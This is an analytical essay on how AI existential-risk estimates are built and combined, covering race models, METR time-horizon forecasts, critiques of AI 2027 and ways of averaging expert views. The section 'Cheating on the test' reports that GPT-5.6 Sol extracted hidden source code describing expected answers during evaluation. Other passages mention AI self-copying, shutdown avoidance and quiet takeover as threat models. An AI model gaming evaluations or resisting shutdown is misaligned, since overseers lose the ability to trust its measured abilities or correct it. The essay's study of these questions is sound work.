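These are competing events, meaning the first to happen rules out the others. An analyst can't work out their order by multiplying fixed probabilities.

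### Which event comes first

Suppose there is a 39% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe within 50 years if nobody found a solution, and an 86% chance that people would find a permanent solution within 50 years if no catastrophe stopped them. If the two are independent, there is a 34% chance that both the catastrophe and the solution would occur within the 50 years if neither prevented the other. The fixed probabilities don't determine which would come first in those cases. The chance of a catastrophe could therefore be as low as 5%, if the solution always comes first, or as high as 39%, if the catastrophe always does.

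To get a single answer, the analyst has to say something about timing. The simplest assumption is that each event has a constant yearly rate. If *a* is the rate for the catastrophe and *b* is the rate for the solution, the chance that the catastrophe comes first, within *T* years, is

*a* / (*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*)*T*))

The fraction is the chance that the catastrophe happens before the competing event. The part in brackets is the chance that either event has happened by year *T*.

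With a catastrophe rate of 1% a year and no possible solution, the chance of catastrophe over 50 years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Adding a 4% yearly chance of a permanent solution cuts it to 0.2 × 0.918, or 18%. The difference grows with time, because the chance of catastrophe approaches 100% if no solution is possible but never exceeds 20% if one is.

The result also depends on assuming constant rates. Suppose nobody can find a solution in the first 30 years, but the yearly rate of finding one then jumps to 10%. The catastrophe rate stays at 1% a year, and the chance of finding a solution within 50 years, if no catastrophe happens first, is still 86%. But the chance that the catastrophe comes first in that period rises from 18% to 32%, because it can happen during the 30 years when a solution can't be found.

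### Small risks over thousands of years

In the race, waiting helps because it gives people time to find a solution. Cappelen and colleagues argue the opposite about oversight, because small risks accumulate. Most safety methods depend on something fallible, such as a human operator who might miss an attack or a shutdown switch that might not work. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, over which even a low chance of failure adds up unless the risks are perfectly correlated.

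A yearly risk of 0.1% compounds to about 10% over a century and 95% over 3,000 years. To keep the total below 5% for 3,000 years, the yearly risk would have to average less than about 1 in 58,000, and no one could verify in advance that it was that low.

This assumes that the yearly risk doesn't keep falling. If it starts at 0.1% and each year is 1% smaller than the year before, the total never exceeds 10%. Cappelen and colleagues expect the yearly risk to grow, because AI systems will keep getting more powerful and old safety methods may not work on new ones. They accept that AI could also help with safety research, but expect safety to fall behind at times, and a few dangerous periods might be enough for a catastrophe. They also see no natural point at which development would stop, since developers with safe systems will be tempted to build stronger ones.

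The risks also have to be at least partly independent from year to year. Suppose the only danger is a 5% chance that all powerful AI systems share a fatal flaw, which would show itself within a decade. The total risk is then 5% after ten years and still 5% after 3,000 years.

The race formula assumes that a solution is permanent, while the accumulation argument assumes that none is. In the 50-year example, suppose that people lose the solution at a rate of 1% a year, perhaps because a new kind of AI makes it useless, and then have to find another. This raises the 50-year risk only from 18% to 21%, but it raises the 1,000-year risk from 20% to 85%. Treating a solution as permanent therefore makes little difference to an estimate with a deadline of 2070, but a large difference to Cappelen and colleagues' argument.

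### Carlsmith's steps as a race

A modeller with experience in health economics applied the idea of competing events to Carlsmith's model in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest in 2023. The author had searched the forums where people discuss AI risk and found many ways of estimating parameters but only one published model structure, Carlsmith's. The essay compares that structure to a hurdles race with one runner, where the only question is whether the runner finishes. The author wanted to know who would finish first, so the new model has three possible outcomes:

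- **Out-of-control AI:** AI systems cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, by way of Carlsmith's steps.
- **A good outcome:** People solve alignment so completely that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero.
- **An unrelated catastrophe:** This could be a permanent totalitarian government, a non-AI disaster such as an asteroid or pandemic, or people deliberately using AI to kill or subjugate humanity.

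The numbers came mainly from the author's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. On average, respondents gave a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if people invent advanced AI, including a 9.7% chance of one caused by out-of-control AI. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the author asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. The author took the rates of other disasters from published estimates and assumed people would invent advanced AI by 2070.

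In a model that uses only the median dates, alignment is always solved a few years too late. But about 20% of the responses put alignment before catastrophe. A simulation therefore drew the dates at random from the survey answers thousands of times and counted how often each came first. It kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages, so that only the change in structure could affect the result.

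The chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% in the version without a race and 6.7% with one, a fall of about a third. (One sentence in the essay calls this an increase of about 30%, but the figures show a decrease.)

The author also tried two extreme dates for the invention of advanced AI, 2024 and 2070. The risk was about twice as high with the earlier date, because it leaves less time to solve alignment. Each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though the author doubted that the model was good enough to support that figure.

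The author acknowledges several weaknesses in the essay. Alignment research might be short of money or expertise rather than time. People might solve the problem in stages, and governments might change their spending on it in response to the danger. Carlsmith's model is more abstract and so avoids some of these questions, but modeling a race requires an assumption about each of them. The author also regretted defining success as zero risk, since people might accept a risk as low as that of nuclear war. Some survey questions were ambiguous, and none asked specifically about catastrophes before 2070. The author assumed that respondents who gave no date for solving alignment thought it was impossible.

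### Did the risk have to fall?

The race could only have lowered the estimate. In each run, Carlsmith's steps lead to catastrophe with the same probabilities as before. The added events, a rescue and rival disasters, can prevent an AI catastrophe by happening first, but they can't cause one. The decision to add them therefore determined the direction of the change, and the survey determined only its size.

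The size is also open to question. When respondents estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, many presumably already allowed for the possibility that researchers would solve alignment in time. If so, including the race subtracts some of those cases twice. The model is meant to avoid this by counting a trivially easy alignment problem as one of the fixed steps, and a hard but solvable one as part of the race. Respondents probably didn't separate the two so neatly.

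The author acknowledges that some of the fall wasn't good news either, because part of the probability moved to other disasters. In the 50-year example, adding other catastrophes at 0.2% a year lowers the chance that AI destroys humanity from 18.4% to 17.8%, since a few of those disasters happen first. But the chance that something destroys humanity rises to 21.4%.

An analyst could just as easily add events that raise the AI risk, such as a war that ends cooperation on safety or a theft that gives a careless group an advanced system. The essay shows that ignoring time can change an estimate by a third, but not that existing estimates are too high.

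### Dates from a doubling time

A race model needs a date when the danger begins. Forecasters often get one from the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR records how long professionals take to do a set of software tasks, and uses that time as each task's length. It then has an AI system try each task several times and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and horizons for other success rates are defined the same way.

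An AI system's time horizon is often misread as the length of time it can work on its own. METR (2026) warns against this misreading and adds that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the growth rate depends on which years the analyst includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. A later chart by Poleg, with data up to April 2026, gives similar doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

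The table shows when models would reach longer time horizons at each rate. It starts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January figures.

| Task length at 50% success | Doublings needed | 88.6 days each | 130.8 days each | 196.5 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 4.9 | February 2027 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
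| One working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | December 2027 | December 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 11.9 | October 2028 | February 2030 | April 2032 |

The fastest and slowest growth rates give dates that are 17 months apart for a one-month task and three and a half years apart for a ten-year task. No one knows which rate to use. A recent period may better reflect what AI companies are doing now, but it contains fewer models. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

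The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. This change alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because the estimates for old models fell and those for new ones rose. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two doubling times don't measure quite the same thing.

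All of this assumes that growth stays exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because small changes in the early data would move the ceiling a long way. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but growth that will level off later can look exponential now.

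### How firm the newest measurements are

The structural assumptions in METR's statistical model matter most for the best AI systems, which can already do most of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests these assumptions, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, the leading system in March 2026. METR had just corrected a mistake that made the fitted curves too shallow and so raised the 50% horizons of recent systems. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

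The standard curve has two parameters for each AI system, one for the 50% horizon and one for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In this model, a capable system should almost never fail a very easy task. Real systems sometimes do, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. Because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

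This means that better performance can lower a model's 50% horizon. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than it really did. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

METR then tried other reasonable choices.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
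| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Errors in the estimated length of tasks | Perhaps 30% lower for the best systems, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop comes from removing RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. Training on published tasks would produce the same pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign that the system had memorised them. METR suspects instead that a handful of tasks has a large influence on the estimate.

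Nobody has timed a person on most of the long tasks, so METR guesses their lengths, and it estimates that 80% of its guesses are within a factor of four of the truth. The tasks that appear longest are probably the ones it has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. To estimate the inflation, METR added extra random errors to the task lengths, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes with all the tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private ones. METR considers the method very uncertain, since adding errors sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

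If the growth rate is right, halving the estimate of the current horizon delays every later forecast date by only one doubling time, or three to six and a half months. But METR's corrections mostly affect the newest systems, so they also change the estimated growth rate. About a year before Opus 4.6 came out, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of one hour. The horizon then doubled about every three months if Opus 4.6's was 12 hours, or about every five months if it was 5 hours 20 minutes.

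### Cheating on the test

METR (2026) had a different problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The system cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. If it counts cheating as success, the horizon is over 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and says that its tasks can't reliably measure a horizon above 16 hours. It still concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems.

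Choosing 71 hours instead of 11.3 would move every projected date 8 months earlier at the fast doubling time and 17 months earlier at the slow one. Choosing 270 hours would move them at least 13 months earlier at the fast doubling time and at least 30 at the slow one.

We also can't tell from this result which doubling time is right. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at the slow rate gives a horizon of about 11 hours by late June 2026, almost exactly METR's standard figure for Sol. The fast rate gives about 28 hours, which is inside that figure's 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours and well below the estimates that treat cheating differently.

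### The growth curves in AI 2027

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a timelines model. The model forecasts when an AI system will be able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One version extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches a threshold. One forecaster set that threshold at 1.5 months of work, and another, Eli Lifland, set it at ten years.

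The forecasters gave roughly a 40% chance that the horizon would grow exponentially and another 40% that it would grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what the second curve implies. If *H*₀ is the starting horizon, *T*₀ is the first doubling time and α is the reduction of 10%, the horizon after time *t* is

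*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − α*t*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when *t* reaches *T*₀/α. The forecasters' typical first doubling time was 4.5 months, which puts this point 45 months after the start. The first ten doublings take 29 months, the next ten take 10 months, and all the remaining doublings together take less than 6 months.

The date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on its starting value. As titotal points out, a system that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would pass a threshold of a trillion years by the same date. The forecasters also fixed α at 10%, with no uncertainty, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

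The forecasters gave some reasons for faster growth, including that going from one-week to one-year tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal found this weak, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. He pointed out that the "exponential" version wasn't exponential either, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research.

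In his most useful test, he fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. Both fitted the past about equally well, and better than the forecasters' curves. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with some argument behind it, and compared when they would reach the forecasters' thresholds.

| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
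|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with one forecaster's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth soon levels off | Never | Never |

titotal didn't endorse any of these curves, and some of them fit only if the analyst ignores part of the data. The first two now look wrong. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in early 2026. To reach 1.5 months of work, or about 250 hours, by the middle of the year, the horizon would have had to double nearly eight times in about five months. The remaining curves still disagree by years.

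Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before publication and accepted some of the criticism. He agreed to remove one argument for superexponential growth and acknowledged that a graph the team had used to present its forecast didn't represent the model. His revised model, published in June 2025, included uncertainty about α and moved his forecasts about two years later, to a median of 2030 in the version he preferred. But it also gave about a 90% chance that growth would eventually become superexponential. titotal saw no good reason for that and thought most of his objections still applied.

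The *AI 2027* team replied that its model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available. Publishing it had let others see where the forecast came from, criticise it and build on it. The team also asked how people should make decisions if no model met titotal's standards. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but says titotal sometimes demands too close a match to past data. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger praises the critique and recalls trying out the code and setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

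The team is right that publishing a flawed model is better than hiding one, and titotal could find these problems only because the code was public. But several curves fit the past about equally well, so the 40% chance given to one particular curve came from judgement, and being the least bad model available doesn't justify it.

### From a date back to a risk

A later arrival date lowers the risk only if people can use the extra time. Suppose the danger starts when advanced AI arrives and is 1% a year from then on, people have a 4% chance each year of finding a permanent solution, and the deadline is 50 years from now.

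| Advanced AI arrives in | People can find the solution before it arrives | They need advanced AI to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| 6 years | 14.0% | 17.8% |
| 20 years | 7.0% | 15.5% |

The first two rows are four years apart, about the same as the gap between the fast and slow projections for ten-year tasks. If researchers can find the solution in advance, those four years lower the risk by nearly three percentage points. If they can't solve the problem until they have advanced AI systems to study, the delay makes almost no difference, and even a perfect forecast of the arrival date would barely narrow the estimate.

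## Combining experts who disagree

Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% each came from one person. A grantmaker or a government is more likely to have estimates from dozens of people and to want a single figure. The analyst must then choose a kind of average and whether to apply it to people's final answers or to their answers at each step. Either choice can change the result several-fold, even though the individual estimates stay the same.

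### Three kinds of average

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle answer. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes 1/9. The analyst then multiplies all *n* people's odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability.

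| Three experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 99% | 36.7% | 10% | 32.5% |

In the second row, the most optimistic expert's estimate falls from 1% to 0.01%. This hardly affects the arithmetic mean, because 1% was already close to zero, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than three quarters. An estimate of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other two experts thought.

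The arithmetic mean is the right figure to bet on if exactly one of the experts' rival theories is true and each is equally likely to be. The two equally weighted machine models that gave 2% and 30% are an example.

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds cite two large tests on real forecasts in which it beat the other two averages. It also handles new evidence consistently. If the experts in the first row all see evidence that doubles their odds, the geometric mean of their odds doubles too, while the odds implied by the arithmetic mean rise by a factor of only 1.6. One sensible rule is to use the geometric mean of odds for people who have each weighed all the evidence, and the arithmetic mean for models that can't all be true. Experts on AI risk fit both descriptions to some extent, so the rule gives little guidance on which average to use for their estimates.

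### Forty-two people and six steps

In 2022, a health-economics modeller who writes under the name Froolow published *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that reached a headline figure of 1.6%. Froolow had surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. (The same survey later supplied the numbers for the race model.)

The questions followed Carlsmith's steps with a few changes. They dropped the 2070 deadline and the step about whether somebody invents advanced AI, which respondents assumed would happen. They also added the condition that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task. Average answers ranged from 57%, for the AI's power growing until it permanently disempowers humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build such systems.

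Froolow borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when simple estimates suggest there should be many. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, so the six answers can come from different people. It multiplies them together and repeats the process 5,000 times.

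Just over half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. The 1.6% is the results' geometric mean of odds, and their arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Froolow gave more figures, all from the same 42 people, in the essay and in replies to readers.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Draw each step separately, take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
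| Draw each step separately, take the median | just under 3% |
| Draw each step separately, take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Take the arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ask people directly for the overall risk, take the geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |

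The highest result is more than 14 times the lowest. Froolow thought the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds were both defensible, and cared more about the shape of the distribution than about the 1.6%. Froolow's main advice to funders was to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, because each calls for a different strategy.

If the 5,000 results describe possible worlds, the right summary of the chance of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, 9.65%. The chance can't be 1.6%, because about 7.6% of the results were above 35%, and those worlds alone would contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the total.

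It's also doubtful that the results describe possible worlds, because they are combinations of survey answers, and the share below 3% depends on who took the survey. A few very low answers had a large effect. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

People's direct answers averaged 23.2%, but the products of each person's six answers about the steps, averaged in the same way, came to 2.3%. Froolow considered the answers consistent because multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7%, but comparing each person's direct answer with their own product is fairer. Some respondents skipped questions, which may explain part of the gap, but a tenfold gap is large. People may have answered too low at each step, as Yudkowsky would expect, or they may have been thinking of ways AI could get out of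 control that the six steps leave out. An average of the step answers would then miss part of what the respondents believed.

### Mixing one person's answers with another's

Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and half of the experts give each step a 90% chance while the other half give each step 10%. If the analyst draws an expert's estimate separately for each step and multiplies the two, there are four equally likely results: 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their mean is 25%, the same as if every expert had given each step 50%, but their median is 9%.

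If the analyst keeps each expert's answers together, there are only two results, 81% and 1%, and the mean is 41%. For any two steps with answers *X* and *Y*,

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The covariance measures how much people who give a high answer to one question also tend to give a high answer to the other. Drawing the answers to the two questions separately sets it to zero. In this example it is 0.16, the difference between 25% and 41%.

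The gap grows with the number of steps. With six steps, separate draws give a mean of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. (This matches Froolow's headline figure only by coincidence, since that figure is a different kind of average.) Keeping each expert's answers together gives (0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶)/2, or 26.6%, which is 17 times as much.

Drawing a probability separately for each step repeats the mistake of multiplying 50% six times to estimate Trump's chance of nomination. If the first step happens, the group that gave it 90% looks more credible, so the chance of the second step should rise from 50% to 82%. Separate draws keep it at 50%.

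Separate draws would be reasonable if experts' disagreements on different questions were unrelated. Someone might, for example, be pessimistic about alignment and optimistic about governments for unrelated reasons. In Froolow's survey, the answers were somewhat related. Five people gave one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. Three people therefore gave at least three low answers. If the 19 low answers had been scattered at random among the 42 respondents, there would have been only about a one in four chance of anyone giving that many.

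Froolow found more positive correlations than negative ones, mostly involving the alignment question, but thought the conclusion would hold despite them. The table partly supports this. Keeping each person's answers together raises the geometric mean of odds only from 1.6% to 2.3%, but it raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to 17.3%. For anyone who wants the betting odds, drawing the answers separately therefore lowered the estimated risk by nearly half.

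The other main objection is that Froolow kept the structure fixed. A search for models with explicit steps and probabilities had found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it that used his steps. Froolow merged some steps to leave four, and the headline result hardly changed. This tested only the number of steps, since the shorter version is still an AND structure.

The conclusion that disagreement makes low-risk worlds more likely depends on treating the steps as requirements for catastrophe. If the two steps in the example are instead requirements for survival, the median chance of survival is 9%, so the median chance of catastrophe is 91%, compared with 75% if everyone had answered 50%. Disagreement therefore lowers the median chance of catastrophe in the first case and raises it in the second. It doesn't change the mean, which stays at 25% in the first case and 75% in the second.

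The Fermi paradox is different because it concerns the distribution itself. If the galaxy is equally likely to contain a million other civilisations or none, the average is 500,000, but there's still a 50% chance that we're alone. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know that chance, so the average was the wrong summary. The average over the possible worlds is the right summary for someone who asks how likely an AI catastrophe is.

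### Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked several researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for his six steps. In 2023, a group of modellers used these probabilities to build an interactive model in the program Analytica. Users can enter their own estimates, choose reviewers, and decide how much uncertainty to add.

The group's description of the model contains several different summary figures, because each comes from different settings.

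| Setting | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One example of a user's own answers | 0.37% |
| Each reviewer's six answers multiplied, then the median reviewer | 9.15% |
| Median answers of all reviewers, with the reviewers' spread added | One result in ten above 17%, one in twenty above 27% |
| A selection of reviewers, with the reviewers' spread added | Half the results below 1%, one in ten above 15% |
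| Carlsmith's answers, no spread | 5% |
| Carlsmith's answers, with a wide spread | Median of about 0.75% |

To add the spread, the model fits a logit-normal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithm of the odds) to the reviewers' answers for each step, then draws each step independently. The modellers interpret the fourth row as a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%. But half of the reviewers who gave all six answers had estimates above 9.15%. Unless the selected reviewers were far more optimistic than the rest, the resulting distribution mostly describes imaginary experts who combine answers from different reviewers.

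The last two rows show how much the independent draws matter. If each reviewer were equally optimistic or pessimistic on all six steps, the median result would stay at Carlsmith's 5% however wide the spread was. With independent draws, it falls to about 0.75%. The modellers warn that this apparent fall in risk is an illusion for anyone making decisions by expected value, because the mean barely changes. They also point out that the apparent risk rises instead if the model lists requirements for survival.

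A few reviewers have no total in the model because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. The 9.15% average therefore leaves out the people who disagreed most about the structure. A better average wouldn't fix this, because those reviewers would need a different model for their numbers.

The modellers tried to allow for such doubts by adding what they call outside views. The user asks how similar arguments have done in the past, instead of going through Carlsmith's steps. For example, forecasts of transformative technology have often been exaggerated, which suggests a lower risk. On the other hand, humans displaced many less intelligent species, and AI might do the same to us. The user gives these arguments a probability, then decides how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's steps.

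Suppose the steps give 9.15%, the outside view gives 1%, and the model takes a simple weighted average. With three times as much weight on the steps, the result is 7.1%, and with equal weights it is 5.1%. If the outside view gives 40% instead, the results are 16.9% and 24.6%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the outside view more weight than the model's default setting did. These weights come from judgement, as do the weights on rival models of a catastrophe.

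### Do people disagree about the inputs or the structure?

When two people give different numbers for the same step, they seem to disagree about an input. In Froolow's survey, the experts and the full group differed most on whether the AI's power would keep growing until humanity lost control. The experts averaged 76% and the full group 57%. On a multiplicative scale, this step accounts for more than half of the gap between their totals of 29.6% and 18.7%.

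But people can also give different numbers because they are answering different questions. Some of Froolow's respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant, and some assumed that no other disaster would happen first while others didn't. Workshop participants found that Carlsmith's step requiring a trillion dollars of damage didn't fit well with a quiet takeover, in which AI systems gain power through manipulation and economic pressure. Someone who expects a quiet takeover might give that step a low probability, which a survey would record as optimism, and still consider AI very dangerous.

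The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out why people disagree about that risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

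The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

The arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. The typical member of either group would reject both figures.

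The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close the gap between a typical pair's estimates by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Forecasts of near-term economic effects and of many AI capabilities mattered even less.

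The groups were much closer when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low wellbeing or extinction within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The worried group's estimate was 1.3 times the sceptics' on this question, compared with 167 times for 2100. The deadline and the list of bad outcomes are both structural choices, and the institute changed them together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The broader question is also easier to agree on because it covers milder disasters. But much of the disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

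Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Suppose these later questions made up five steps. To reach their totals, the sceptics would need to give each step about 27% and the worried group about 74%. Neither answer is outlandish for a single step, but multiplied over five steps they produce the 167-fold difference. If the analyst drew each step separately from the two groups, the mean would be 2.9% instead of 10%. The five equal steps are only my illustration, and the participants didn't use this structure.

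Some of the disagreement was about whether such a structure is useful at all, and changing one input wouldn't persuade someone who distrusts the whole model. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that these arguments helped much with forecasting. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly.

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general. It found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views is sensible if the peers are well informed, but it makes agreement among 11 people weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view separately. The institute's researchers later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*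 (Rosenberg 2025), with a subtitle that refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, suggests reporting two numbers instead of one. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which CSET calls Belief, and could be as high as 4/6, which it calls Plausibility. The gap between the two shows how much people don't know. An average would hide that gap, so two numbers are a better way to report deep disagreement than a single figure such as 10%. But somebody still has to decide which sides could have a star, so the method doesn't help with possibilities that nobody has thought of.

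### Two hundred and forty-one language models

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He took the question from an earlier survey of AI researchers and, in November 2026, put it to each model five times at each available setting.

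| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The language models' mean estimate is lower than the researchers', but their median is twice as high. A few very high answers pull the researchers' mean up, while the language models' answers are so close together that the choice of average hardly matters. The researchers' answers ranged from exactly 0% to exactly 100%, so an analyst couldn't calculate their geometric mean of odds without altering some answers.

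Such close agreement is weaker evidence from language models than it would be from independent experts, because the models were trained on much of the same text, which probably included published surveys on this question. In 18% of the models' explanations, there were references to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may suggest a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among people.

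Under the formula for climate models with shared ancestors, the 241 language models would count as only about two independent ones if the errors of every pair had a correlation of 0.5. Nobody knows the real correlation, because that would require knowing the true risk. Nobody can infer it from the narrow spread either, because the language models would agree just as closely if they had all copied an estimate that was ten times too high.

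Some patterns in the answers are harder to explain by copying alone. More expensive language models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. But cheaper and more expensive models may also differ in their training data, and Kauk treats price as only a rough guide to ability. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, without giving higher estimates. This could reflect a better understanding of the subject or more overlap in their training.

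Even if the answers were independent, they would reveal little about the structure behind each estimate. The prompt required a probability, a range, a main cause and a short explanation, but not a list of steps or how to combine them. One language model could reach 10% by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, another by adding up the probabilities of several routes to catastrophe, and a third by repeating a survey result.

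The language models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers, but the prompt let them choose from only four causes, with no "other" option. A better test of structure would be to have each system list its own routes to catastrophe before seeing any other list, as independent reviewers do with hazards at a chemical plant. Systems trained on the same arguments might still leave out the same routes.

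## What the estimates can support in policy

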